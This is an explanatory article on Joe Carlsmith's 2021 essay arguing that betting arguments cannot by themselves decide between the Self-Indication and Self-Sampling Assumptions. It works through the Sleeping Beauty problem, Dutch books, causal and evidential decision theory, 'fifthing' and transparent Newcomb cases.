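# Joe Carlsmith on whether betting arguments settle anthropic probability

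## Sleeping Beauty and the first arguments from betting, 2000 to 2008

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions about the world from the fact that one exists in a particular situation. Philosophers disagree about which rule it should follow, and some have tried to settle the disagreement by asking which rule leads to sensible bets. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this method in 2021, in the third of four essays called *SIA > SSA*. He concludes that arguments about bets cannot by themselves decide between the two best-known rules, the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) and the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). How people should bet depends on decision theory and what they care about, as well as what they believe, and Carlsmith thinks one can ask what to believe without asking how to bet.

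The series argues for SIA. Carlsmith first sets out the two rules, then makes most of his case against SSA in the second essay. *SIA > SSA, part 4* (Carlsmith, 2021) defends SIA against its best-known objection, that a philosopher who followed it could become almost certain of a cosmological theory without doing any experiments, merely because the theory implies that more people are in our situation. The essay on betting comes between these two essays, and Carlsmith calls it an aside. It adds no new argument for SIA, but explains why he built his case without the betting arguments that some of his readers would have put first. Many of those betting arguments concern the Sleeping Beauty puzzle.

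### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all of this in advance, but she can't tell one awakening from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

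Adam Elga brought the problem into the philosophical literature in 2000, though Arnold Zuboff had devised similar cases earlier and Robert Stalnaker supplied the name. Elga argued that Beauty's credence in heads, meaning her degree of belief expressed as a probability, should be 1/3. If the coin landed tails, she cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should give those two possibilities equal credence. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait to toss it until afterwards, and 1/2 is the right credence for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed. She should therefore give "heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" equal credence too. All three possibilities are then equally likely, and only one involves heads. Thirders, as philosophers call those who agree with Elga, add that in a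 thousand runs about 500 of the 1,500 or so awakenings would follow heads.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty was certain on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so Lewis argued that she learns nothing relevant to the coin when she wakes and should keep her Sunday credence. Those who agree with him are called halfers.

### What the two rules imply

SIA and SSA turn these answers into general policies. For each possible world, let *n* be the number of observers in your exact epistemic situation, meaning those who have just the evidence that you have. Let *r* be the number of observers in the reference class, the group from which SSA treats you as a random draw. In Beauty's case each awakening counts as a separate observer. The rules are then:

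- SIA: multiply the prior probability of each world by *n*, and rescale so that the results sum to 1.
- SSA: multiply the prior probability of each world by *n*/*r*, and rescale in the same way.

When Beauty wakes, *n* is 1 if the coin landed heads and 2 if it landed tails. Under SIA, the weights of heads and tails are therefore 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 2, a ratio of one to two, so her credence in heads is 1/3. Under SSA, if the reference class consists of Beauty's awakenings in the experiment, *n*/*r* is 1/1 for heads and 2/2 for tails, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2.

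Then Beauty learns that it is Monday. Only one awakening in each world now shares her evidence, so *n* is 1 either way, and SIA gives heads a credence of 1/2. SSA's reference class for tails still includes the Tuesday awakening, so *n*/*r* is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. Under SSA, her credence in heads therefore rises to 2/3, even though the fair coin may not have been tossed yet. Lewis granted that this result of his position was puzzling, but accepted it. Carlsmith considers it a strong objection to SSA, because in versions with many more awakenings or people, the same reasoning leads to near certainty about a future toss.

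Some halfers avoid the jump by staying at 1/2 after they learn the day. These double halfers often rule out the worlds that their evidence excludes and keep the relative probabilities of the rest the same. In *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, Conitzer (2015) follows earlier usage in calling this the Halfer Rule. SSA gives the same results if the reference class includes only those in your exact epistemic situation, because *n*/*r* then equals 1 in every remaining world, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged.

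Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, derives all three positions from one formula, which helps show where they differ. Let α be the prior probability that today is Monday given heads, and let β be the prior probability that today is Monday given tails. "Prior" means before Beauty takes account of being awake, when she might still be sleeping through Tuesday. Beauty's credence in heads is then α/(1 + α) when she wakes and α/(α + β) after she learns that it is Monday.

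| Position | α | β | Heads, on waking | Heads, knowing it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (SIA) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (SSA, Lewis) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For a thirder, being awake is evidence, because Beauty might have been asleep today. A Lewisian halfer gives that possibility no weight from the start. As Milano notes, the double halfer's position is awkward, because setting β to 1 means being sure that, if the coin landed tails, today is Monday, and the story stipulates that Beauty does not know the day. On this account the disagreement is about priors, which makes it hard to settle by argument. Much of the appeal of bets is that they seem to offer a test that does not depend on intuitions about what Beauty has learned.

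### Bets as a test of belief

Someone with a credence of 1/2 in a proposition should accept a bet on it that pays back at least twice the stake. At a credence of 1/3, the bet must pay back at least three times the stake. Some theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, went further and identified a person's credence with the odds that the person regards as fair. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, note that the arguments need only a much weaker claim, that a credence makes certain bets reasonable, other things being equal. One of these other things is that the person values money in proportion to its amount.

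Given that link, one can criticise beliefs through the bets they license. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. According to the argument, if a person's credences make every bet in the set acceptable, something is wrong with the credences. Frank Ramsey used the idea in the 1920s to argue that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. The Dutch books in the Sleeping Beauty debate are diachronic, meaning the bookie offers the bets at different times. Not everyone thinks a diachronic book shows that credences are flawed, since people do change their minds, but Beauty's case is unusual because she can foresee exactly how her credence will change.

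How Beauty should bet also depends on how she gets from her credences to a decision. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news, counting whatever it reveals about other choices correlated with it. The two theories agree about bets at a racetrack. They differ for Beauty because, if the coin landed tails, she wakes twice with the same evidence and habits of thought and gets the same offer each time, so she almost certainly makes the same decision on both days.

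Suppose Beauty would lose 10 on the bet if the coin landed tails, and the losses from both awakenings come out of the same bank account. If she follows CDT, she treats her choice at the other awakening as outside her control and counts a loss of 10 under tails. If she follows EDT, she reasons that by accepting now she would learn that she accepts on the other day too, so she counts a loss of 20. Her credence in heads is the same in both calculations.

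### Hitchcock's Dutch book

Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, constructed a Dutch book against halfers, and so an argument for 1/3. On Sunday a bookie sells Beauty a ticket that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At every awakening he sells her a ticket that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, tabulates her net gains along these lines:

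| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −15 | +15 |
| Monday's bet | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT has credence 1/2 in heads on Sunday, so she expects to break even on the first ticket. Her credence is still 1/2 at each awakening, so the ticket she is offered then is also worth exactly what it costs. She is indifferent to all of these bets, but if the bookie adds a penny to each, she will want them all. She then loses almost 5 however the coin lands. Her mistake, if it is one, is to price the waking bet as though she will make it only once, when she makes it twice if the coin lands tails. A double halfer who follows CDT loses in the same way, since only her credence on waking matters here.

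A thirder turns down the waking ticket because she expects to lose about 3.3 on it (1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10). She will risk 10 only if she can win 20 on heads. At those odds the bets no longer guarantee a loss, because with Sunday's bet included she gains 5 on heads and loses 5 on tails. Bradley and Leitgeb give the general reason. Let *y* be the even stake on Sunday, and let *x* be the amount she risks at each awakening to win 2*x*. Her total is 2*x* − *y* on heads and *y* − 2*x* on tails. Each is the negative of the other, so they cannot both be losses.

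A bookie could try to exploit the thirder, whose credence in heads drops from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, by selling her two bets. The first, on Sunday, is an even bet of 15 on heads. The second, on Monday, loses her 20 on heads and wins her 10 on tails. She would lose 5 overall either way, but only if the bookie stays away on Tuesday. If Beauty knows that he comes only on Mondays, she can infer the day from his arrival, so her credence returns to 1/2 and she declines the second bet. If he comes at every awakening, she wins the second bet twice under tails and finishes 5 ahead. The scheme therefore works only if Beauty is misinformed about the betting, and anyone who is misinformed can be exploited. Hitchcock avoided this objection to his own Dutch book by having the bookie sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty, with the same memory loss, so that he never knows anything she does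 not.

Bradley and Leitgeb, writing two years after Hitchcock, agreed with his arithmetic but rejected his conclusion. They argued that Beauty should bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3, but that this gives her no reason to have that credence. They offered other cases in which the odds you should bet at don't match your credence. In one, a fair coin has landed and someone offers you a bet on heads. If the coin landed heads, a trickster has replaced all the money with perfect forgeries; if it landed tails, the money is real. You should refuse the bet at any odds because you can win only worthless paper, even though your credence in heads is still 1/2.

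Their other case is closer to Beauty's. If the coin lands tails, you face two real bets on heads in a row. If it lands heads, you face one real bet and hallucinate another, and you cannot tell which is which. Your experience is the same either way, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2. The offer in front of you could be the first real bet under tails, the second real bet under tails, the real bet under heads, or the hallucinated one, each with a probability of 1/4. At even odds and a stake of *s*, these possibilities are worth −*s*, −*s*, +*s* and 0, for an average loss of *s*/4. You should therefore refuse the bet, even though your credence in heads is still 1/2. Replacing the hallucination with dreamless sleep and adding amnesia turns this case into Sleeping Beauty. Bradley and Leitgeb conclude that credences are a poor guide to betting whenever a bet's size or existence is correlated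 with the outcome and the bettor cannot tell how large the bet is, or whether it exists.

That last substitution matters more than it seems to, because the hallucinator puts a quarter of her credence on the possibility that the coin landed heads and the present bet is unreal. If she learns that the bet is real, three equally likely possibilities remain, one of which is heads, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Beauty, once awake, knows that her bet is real, so a thirder can claim that the example supports 1/3. The halfer will answer that Beauty never had a fourth possibility to eliminate, since she could not have been asleep and wondering about it. This returns the argument to where Elga and Lewis left it. The example still supports the general lesson about correlated bets, but that lesson does not show that Beauty's credence is 1/2.

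### Draper and Pust's Dutch book

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, also found Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism unconvincing. Their own worry about Hitchcock's book goes back to a point that Frank Arntzenius made in 2002. A halfer who follows CDT accepts the waking bets, while a halfer who follows EDT counts the tails loss twice and declines them. An argument against a belief should not depend on the believer's decision theory, so Draper and Pust looked for a book that would work against both kinds of halfer.

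They moved the later bet to a point at which the researchers have told Beauty that it is Monday. The bookie now needs just two bets, one on Sunday and one on Monday after the announcement. The following figures will do:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | −14 | +16 |
| Monday's bet, once she knows the day | +11 | −19 |
| Total | −3 | −3 |

On Sunday a Lewisian halfer has a credence of 1/2 in heads and expects to gain 1 from the first bet. On Monday, once she knows the day, her credence in heads is 2/3, so she expects to gain 2/3 × 11 − 1/3 × 19 = 1 from the second bet. She accepts both and loses 3 for certain. She can work out on Sunday that she will take the second bet, which has an expected loss of 4 by her Sunday credence. But refusing the first bet would not stop her from taking the second, and she would only give up the 1 she expects to gain from the first.

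Switching to EDT does not help her either. EDT made a difference to Hitchcock's book because a second awakening, with the same evidence, faced the same bet. Here, if the coin landed tails, Beauty will wake again on Tuesday, but nobody will then offer her a bet for Mondays only. Accepting on Monday is therefore evidence about only one bet, so EDT and CDT give the same expected values, and her betting odds match her credence as they would in an ordinary bet. The bookie also has no private information to exploit, because Beauty can know the whole schedule from the start and already knows it is Monday when he makes his offer.

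The book exploits the predictable jump to 2/3. Under Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, someone who is certain today that she will hold a particular credence tomorrow should hold it already, barring things like expected memory loss. A thirder seems to break the principle too, since she knows on Sunday that she will wake on Monday with a credence of 1/3. Conitzer considers Lewis's breach more serious because the halfer knows what day it is when her credence is 2/3. By contrast, to exploit the thirder's shift on Monday, a bookie would have to know the day when she does not.

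Draper and Pust's Dutch book is an argument against having a credence of 2/3 in heads after learning that it is Monday, although they presented it as an argument for 1/3. Thirders and double halfers both have a credence of 1/2 in heads once they know that it is Monday, so they expect to lose 4 on the second bet and refuse it. Conitzer makes explicit that the book works against some halfers, whichever decision theory they follow, but fails against those who stay at 1/2. Hitchcock's book still guarantees a loss for double halfers who follow CDT, but those who follow EDT avoid a sure loss from either book.

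Halfers face a different problem, which Conitzer showed without using bets. Suppose the researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both days, again with amnesia. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she cannot tell the coins apart. She wakes and sees heads. Her credence that the two coins landed the same way should surely be 1/2, as on Sunday, because one fair coin's result carries no information about whether the other matches it. Under the Halfer Rule, however, she rules out the world with two tails and gives equal credence to the three that remain. Only one of those has matching coins, so her credence falls to 1/3. It would also have fallen to 1/3 if she had seen tails, and it will return to 1/2 as soon as someone tells her the day, whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Thirders avoid this problem. Of the four possible awakenings at which Beauty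 sees heads, two belong to the world in which both coins landed heads, so her credence that the coins match stays at 1/2.

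## Carlsmith's example: one bet, several decision theories

Carlsmith tests a simpler argument than Hitchcock's, with a single bet and no Sunday ticket. At each awakening, Beauty can take a bet that wins her 10 dollars if the coin landed heads and loses her 10 if it landed tails. A halfer is willing to take it, but if the coin landed tails she takes it twice, so she either wins 10 or loses 20. On average, she loses 5 dollars per experiment. A thirder takes the bet only if heads wins her at least 20 dollars, and at 20 she breaks even on average. This seems to show that Beauty should be a thirder.

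The argument assumes that a halfer will accept the bet. Carlsmith, citing Arntzenius's *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (2002), points out that a halfer who follows EDT will refuse it if she cares about her other awakening. Her credence in heads is still 1/2, but she counts the tails loss twice, so she weighs a gain of 10 against a loss of 20. The condition about caring is needed because Carlsmith treats each awakening as a separate decision-maker, who may or may not care what happens to the other.

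### The prize Beauty needs

Suppose the loss on tails stays at 10 per awakening. How large must the prize on heads be before Beauty is willing to bet? Call the prize *X* and her credence in heads *p*. If she follows CDT she counts one loss, so she breaks even when *p* × *X* = (1 − *p*) × 10. If she follows EDT she counts both losses, so she breaks even when *p* × *X* = (1 − *p*) × 20. Putting in 1/2 and 1/3 for *p* gives four results:

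| | Gain and loss balance when | Prize needed | Credence in heads the odds suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT halfer | 1/2 × 10 = 1/2 × 10 | 10 | 1/2 |
| CDT thirder | 1/3 × 20 = 2/3 × 10 | 20 | 1/3 |
| EDT halfer | 1/2 × 20 = 1/2 × 20 | 20 | 1/3 |
| EDT thirder | 1/3 × 40 = 2/3 × 20 | 40 | 1/5 |

The last column gives the credence a bookmaker would infer, using the formula 10/(10 + *X*), if he assumed that Beauty's odds match her beliefs. He would be right about both followers of CDT and wrong about both followers of EDT.

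If Beauty evaluates the bet on Sunday, before the experiment begins, the break-even prize is 20. A policy of accepting gives her an even chance of winning *X* once or losing 10 twice, so it breaks even when 1/2 × *X* = 1/2 × 20. Yamada, in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, stresses that this prize does not depend on what Beauty will believe when she wakes. If the researchers repeat the experiment many times, only a prize of 20 leaves both Beauty and the bookie without a predictable profit or loss. If Beauty treats any other prize as fair, the bookie can add a Sunday bet that guarantees her a loss.

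A result in Briggs (2009), *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, explains why two of the four combinations give a prize of 20. To match the Sunday calculation, Beauty has to account for the number of awakenings exactly once. A CDT thirder does this in her credence, by giving tails twice the weight of heads, and an EDT halfer does it in the payoff, by doubling the loss. A CDT halfer doesn't account for the number at all, and an EDT thirder counts it in both her credence and the payoff. If tails led to *n* awakenings instead of two, the prize would be 10 for a CDT halfer, 10*n* for a CDT thirder or an EDT halfer, and 10*n*² for an EDT thirder. With 100 awakenings, an EDT thirder would demand a prize of 100,000 to risk 10 each time, although 1,000 would be enough to break even.

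Carlsmith compares Beauty's position with that of someone whose stakes depend on the result. Suppose you are offered a bet on a fair coin that wins you 10 if it landed heads and loses you 20 if it landed tails. You would lose 5 on average, so you should decline, and nobody would conclude that you think tails is more likely. In Yamada's example the stake is fixed, but the government refunds half of every losing gambler's stake. You can then reasonably risk 1 to win 1/2 on a fair coin, because you stand to lose only 1/2. Yamada thinks that Bradley and Leitgeb's example, which involves hallucinations, makes the gap between odds and credence look stranger than it is. The two can differ whenever the bettor knows that she stands to lose more or less than the stake on the ticket.

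### Is the CDT halfer making a mistake?

Against a halfer who follows CDT, the simple argument gets its arithmetic right, since she does accept a bet that loses money on average. Whether this discredits her credence is less clear. A blog post from 2008, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, defends her with a bet that wins 60 on heads and loses 40 on tails. At a credence of 1/2, her expected gains over the whole experiment are:

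| | If she accepts at any other awakening | If she refuses at any other awakening |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts now | −10 | +10 |
| Refuses now | −20 | 0 |

Beauty is 10 better off if she accepts now, whatever she does at the other awakening. But she expects to lose 10 if she always accepts, and nothing if she always refuses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Arntzenius had drawn the same comparison. In Beauty's case, the other player is a copy of herself, who will almost certainly make the same choice.

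The halfer should refuse the bet according to EDT and accept it according to CDT. The post sides with CDT and concludes that her losses do not make her irrational. She would like to be someone who refuses on both days, but on waking she can decide only about the present offer, and refusing it would cost her 10 in expectation. Readers who think EDT is right will say she has made a mistake, but they will blame her decision theory and need not fault her credence.

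Yamada finds a related difficulty for thirders who follow CDT. They demand the right prize, but Yamada argues that they cannot defend this demand by pointing to the halfer's total losses. A bet on Monday does not cause the bet on the later day, and under CDT Beauty should ignore losses that her present choice does not cause. Yamada's argument goes a little too far, because on Sunday a causal decision theorist can compare policies by their effects, and a policy adopted then would affect both days. But that comparison only shows which betting habits are useful, and a habit can be useful even if Beauty's belief about the coin is neither true nor reasonable.

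### Betting like a fifth-er

The EDT thirder needs a prize of 40 to risk 10. Those are the odds one would expect from someone with a credence of 1/5 in heads, so Carlsmith says that she bets like a "fifth-er", even though her credence is 1/3. In his doctoral thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), he adds that the 1/5 figure comes only from naively inferring her credence from her odds, which he says one should not do.

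Her odds can still cost her money. Suppose the prize is 30. On Sunday she would like to accept at every awakening, for an expected gain of 5 (1/2 × 30 − 1/2 × 20). When she wakes, she calculates 1/3 × 30 − 2/3 × 20, expects to lose about 3.3, and refuses. Briggs, in a chapter published separately in 2010 as *Putting a Value on Beauty*, shows that a bookie can also take the other side of the bet and guarantee her a loss:

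| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +15 | −15 |
| Monday's bet | −20 | +5 |
| Tuesday's bet | none | +5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

The Sunday bet is an even bet on a fair coin, so the EDT thirder is indifferent to it. On waking, she gives heads a credence of 1/3 and counts both payments under tails, so the waking bet is worth 1/3 × −20 + 2/3 × 10 = 0, and she is indifferent to that too. If a few cents are added to each bet, she accepts both and loses almost 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

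This book resembles the failed scheme against thirders, which worked only if the bookie stayed away on Tuesday. Briggs cuts the payment on tails from 10 to 5, so the bookie can come at every awakening and tell Beauty his plans in advance. A CDT thirder now refuses the bet, because she counts the payment only once and expects to lose 3.3. An EDT halfer also refuses, because she expects to lose 5.

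Briggs also proves that nobody can make a Dutch book against an agent who accounts for the number of awakenings exactly once, if her underlying beliefs about the world are coherent and she updates them in the standard way. Briggs imagines a second agent who bets only once in each possible world, with every payoff scaled up by the expected number of awakenings. Paul Teller showed in 1973 that an agent who bets only once and updates in this way is safe from Dutch books. Any Dutch book against Beauty could be converted into one against this second agent, so no Dutch book against Beauty exists. CDT thirders and EDT halfers are therefore both safe.

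Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. If so, the right credence in heads depends on which decision theory is right. The arithmetic supports only the weaker claim that some combinations of belief and decision theory lead to bad bets. It does not show which of the two an EDT thirder should give up, or whether she could keep both and bet differently.

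### Why fifthing is no special fault of SIA

Carlsmith points out that followers of SSA sometimes fifth too. This is his reply to the objection that followers of EDT should reject SIA because it makes Beauty a thirder and so leads them to fifth. In his example, the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but if it landed heads, a bell rings about an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. Before the hour is up, she gives a credence of 1/4 to each of four possibilities (heads or tails, Monday or Tuesday). If the hour passes in silence, she rules out "heads and Tuesday". The three remaining possibilities are equally likely and only one is heads, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

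SSA gives the same answer if its reference class contains all of Beauty's awakenings, of which there are two in each world. Once the hour has passed in silence, one awakening fits her evidence if the coin landed heads, and both do if it landed tails. The weights are 1/2 × 1/2 for heads and 1/2 × 1 for tails, a ratio of one to two. If someone then offers her the bet and she follows EDT, she will count two losses under tails and demand a prize of 40, as a follower of SIA would.

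The example adapts a story that Cian Dorr used in 2002 to defend thirding. In Dorr's version, Beauty gets a weaker drug if the coin lands heads, so her memories of Monday return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. Bradley (2003), in *Sleeping Beauty*, objected that we can learn nothing from this about the original problem, where Beauty has no chance of discovering that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads. But Bradley agreed that her credence in heads in the variant should be 1/3, since returning memories would have made her certain of heads, so their absence must count against it. Carlsmith's point about fifthing requires only a credence of 1/3 in the variant, so it holds even if Beauty should be a halfer in the original problem.

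Dorr's position shows that one can be a thirder in practice without accepting SIA. *A challenge for halfers* says that 1/3 is exactly right only when the coin makes no difference to the expected amount of conscious, minimally rational life in the universe. If Beauty knew that she was the only rational being and would be conscious for twice as long on tails, Dorr thinks her credence should be 1/2. In ordinary cases the difference from 1/3 is negligible. SSA with a broad reference class also puts her credence very close to 1/3. Carlsmith's thesis has a similar case with a million chimpanzees in the reference class. If a million other observers exist however the coin lands, Beauty's awakenings make up about one in a million of the class on heads and two in a million on tails. Anyone who reasons like this and follows EDT will be close to fifthing in the original experiment, even without the bell.

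Carlsmith goes further and says that every altruistic follower of EDT is sometimes a fifth-er, unless she is updateless, meaning that she acts on the policy that was best by an earlier prior. This is too strong, because under minimal-reference-class SSA, silence rules out neither heads nor tails, so Beauty stays at 1/2 and demands 20. But she then treats the bell as proof of heads when it rings and as irrelevant when it doesn't, which is inconsistent with Bradley's reasoning. Paul Christiano has proposed a version of EDT that avoids fifthing because it doesn't update on one's observations.

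### What Beauty cares about

So far the bettor has cared, at each awakening, about the total won or lost across both. Carlsmith notes that she need not. Suppose that at each awakening she spends her winnings before going back to sleep and doesn't care what she gets at the other. An EDT halfer still expects to lose 10 at the other awakening if she loses 10 at this one, but she no longer minds. She will accept a prize of 10, and an EDT thirder will accept 20, just as they would if they followed CDT.

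The figures are the same if Beauty cares about the average result per awakening, since losing 10 twice is an average loss of 10. But the best policy on Sunday also changes, because a prize of 10 now breaks even when judged by that average. The EDT halfer therefore still bets at the odds she would have chosen in advance, while the EDT thirder demands twice as much. If a second loss of 10 matters only half as much to Beauty as the first, an EDT halfer needs a prize of 15 and an EDT thirder needs 30.

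When the bettors are different people, it is harder to assume that each cares about the others. In one case in Carlsmith's thesis, God tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and nine if it lands tails, and everyone wakes in darkness. SIA gives each person a credence of 1/10 in heads, while SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class contains only these people. Suppose someone offers each of them a bet that pays a prize on heads and loses 10 on tails. Those who care only about themselves will need a prize of 90 if they follow SIA and 10 if they follow SSA. If they follow EDT and care equally about everyone's winnings, the prizes rise to 810 and 90. An outsider who saw one of them insist on a prize of 90 could not tell a selfish follower of SIA from an altruistic follower of SSA.

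Judging Beauty by the accuracy of her beliefs instead of her winnings raises the same question of whether to use totals or averages, and the same disagreement about correlated choices that divided the bettors. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. Let *q* be Beauty's credence in heads. If her inaccuracy at both tails awakenings counts, the expected total is 1/2 × (1 − *q*)² + 1/2 × 2*q*², which is lowest when *q* is 1/3. If one takes the average within each world instead, the factor of 2 disappears and the best value of *q* is 1/2. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should use the total and evidential decision theorists the average. For an evidential decision theorist, being wrong now is already evidence of being wrong at the other awakening, so in Briggs's view adding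 up the scores would give tails too much weight.

Betting odds alone do not identify a credence. If Beauty insists on a prize of 20, she might be a thirder who follows CDT, a halfer who follows EDT, or a thirder who follows EDT but cares only about the present awakening. This defeats the simple argument for thirding, because inferring her credence from her bets requires knowing her decision theory and her values. A betting argument can still succeed if it holds these fixed or uses bets for which they make no difference, as Draper and Pust tried to do by waiting until Beauty knew it was Monday.

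## Carlsmith's case for separating belief from betting, 2021 to 2022

Carlsmith thinks Beauty can work out what to believe about the coin, and then work out how to bet on it as a separate question. He resists the conclusion that if her betting odds don't reveal her credence, she has none and needs only a betting policy.

### Demanding 20 while expecting heads half the time

Carlsmith's example is the EDT halfer who cares about her other awakening and therefore demands a prize of 20 dollars. He writes that she can then step out of her room and expect to see a heads-up coin with the same confidence as after any other toss. He allows that this expectation may be wrong, but argues that her bets alone don't show that it is.

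A footnote in his thesis adds a second case, in which someone tosses a coin to decide whether to poison your sandwich. You can take a bet that wins you 100 dollars if the sandwich is poisoned and costs you 100 if it is not. You refuse because money is worth less if you are about to die, but your credence that the sandwich is poisoned can still be 1/2. As with the forged banknotes in Bradley and Leitgeb's example, the event you are betting on changes the value of the winnings.

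A sceptic may ask what a credence amounts to if it does not show up in the odds. In the sandwich case, it would show up if the money went to or came from a friend whose welfare you valued equally either way, because you would then accept even odds. A similar change works for Beauty. Suppose the researchers ask for her decision at every awakening but carry out the bet only once, after the experiment. If she follows EDT, she now counts a single loss of 10 under tails. A halfer will accept a prize of 10 and a thirder will demand 20, so their odds match their credences again.

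This helps Carlsmith, because an EDT halfer and a CDT thirder who both demand 20 in the original bet still differ in a belief that other choices could reveal. But it also limits what the example can establish, because a credence that can't be inferred from one bet may still be tied to bets in general. Someone who defines credence by a person's dispositions to bet could accept everything Carlsmith says about the prize of 20. To defeat the simple argument for thirding, he needs only the weaker claim that credence can't be inferred from one bet.

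### Does Beauty also expect for two?

In the essay, Carlsmith raises an objection to his own example and answers it with "Maybe, maybe." Beauty bets for two awakenings if the coin landed tails, so perhaps she also forms her expectations for two. If she cares about the other awakening's money, she may also care whether its beliefs are accurate. If she will feel a little pleasure when she steps out and finds she was right, she should want both awakenings to feel it. Expecting would then be a kind of betting, and whatever makes her demand 20 should also change what she expects.

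One can take the objection further than Carlsmith does. Suppose Beauty calls heads or tails as she leaves the room, and a correct call gives her one unit of pleasure. Calling heads is worth 1/2 × 1. Calling tails is worth 1/2 × 2, since both awakenings will make the same call and both will be right if the coin landed tails. An EDT halfer who adds up the pleasure should therefore call tails. But she used a credence of 1/2 in heads to reach that decision, and nothing in the calculation gives her a reason to change it. To draw a conclusion about her belief from her call, the objector must also claim that expecting something is an act one chooses for its results. If that were so, her belief about the coin would also depend on whether she adds up her awakenings' pleasures or averages them, since averaging makes the two calls equally good. That consequence counts heavily against the objection,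 although some who measure beliefs by their accuracy accept it.

Carlsmith does let concern for copies matter in another example, which appears in the series and in the thesis. A boulder is rolling towards a puppy. If it swerves, a machine that you have programmed will create a trillion copies of you, each in a sealed white room. Before you know the outcome, you shut yourself in a room of the same kind. Under SIA, you should think before you go in that the puppy will almost certainly die. Once you are inside, you should think the boulder has probably swerved, because far more people would be in your situation if it had. The example raises the question of whether you should leave your future self a note saying that the puppy is dead.

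Carlsmith answers that whether to leave the note depends on whose beliefs you want to be accurate. Suppose the boulder has a one-in-a-million chance of swerving. If everyone in a white room believes the note, a trillion copies will be wrong when the boulder swerves, or a million people on average. If you leave no note and they all follow SIA, about one person will be wrong on average, but that person will nearly always be the original you. Someone who cares only about the original should leave the note, but someone who cares equally about the copies should not.

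Leaving a note is an action, so the choice depends on what you value. The person in the room who finds no note still has to decide what the evidence supports. Carlsmith can therefore accept that values affect which beliefs one should spread without accepting that they affect which beliefs are reasonable.

### Questions about what is true

His other main reason is that anthropic questions seem to him to be about what kind of world he lives in. When he wonders whether there is a multiverse of a certain type, or whether the universe contains a vast number of copies of him, he does not feel that he is asking which scenarios would give his choices the highest stakes, or what an earlier version of himself would have committed to doing.

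One reader of the essay replied that most of its examples are about the worlds that many copies live in, and that judging how well the copies have answered a question requires scoring their answers and combining the scores somehow. That is a fair point about judging a rule for forming beliefs, but each copy's question, such as how the coin landed or whether the multiverse exists, still has a true answer that does not depend on the scoring.

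Carlsmith also makes the practical argument that you often can't decide how to bet until you have some picture of the world. People have used anthropic reasoning to ask whether humanity's place in history means we will never reach the stars, whether there are many simulations of us, and whether life's evolution on Earth is evidence of how common intelligence is elsewhere. The naive approach is to answer these questions first and then decide what to do about them.

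This argument proves less than Carlsmith might want. On Sunday, Beauty can use the probability of a fair coin and the number of bets she will face to work out that she should demand 20. She needs a picture of the world to do that, but not a view about what she will learn from waking up. Someone who bets by a policy chosen in advance doesn't need the credences that SIA and SSA disagree about. The stronger part of his case is that a person can want to know the answer even when no decision depends on it.

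### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Carlsmith is surprised that some writers on anthropics adjust their beliefs to bet a certain way, when they could "just, you know," bet that way. The same complaint could be made against Briggs's advice that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists halfers, at least so far as that advice rests on avoiding Dutch books.

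He compares them with someone facing a version of Newcomb's problem. You see two transparent boxes, one holding 1,000 dollars and the other a million, and you may take both or only the one with the million. A very reliable predictor put the million there only if it predicted that you would leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The money is already there, so taking both boxes makes you 1,000 dollars richer than taking one. But people who would take both seldom see the million. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, a policy of taking one box when both are full yields about 990,000 dollars on average, while a policy of taking both yields 11,000.

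You might therefore want to be someone who takes one box. You could manage this by adopting strange rules of evidence that lead you to believe the boxes are opaque. You would then no longer be sure of the million, and EDT would tell you to take one box. Carlsmith thinks you should instead take one box while knowing that both are full. Updateless decision theories appeal to him partly because they let you do this without distorting your beliefs.

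He suspects that the same applies to fifthing. On Sunday, an EDT thirder wants to accept a bet with a prize of 30, but on waking she refuses it. If she thinks Sunday's policy was right, she can accept the bet and keep her credence of 1/3 rather than become a halfer.

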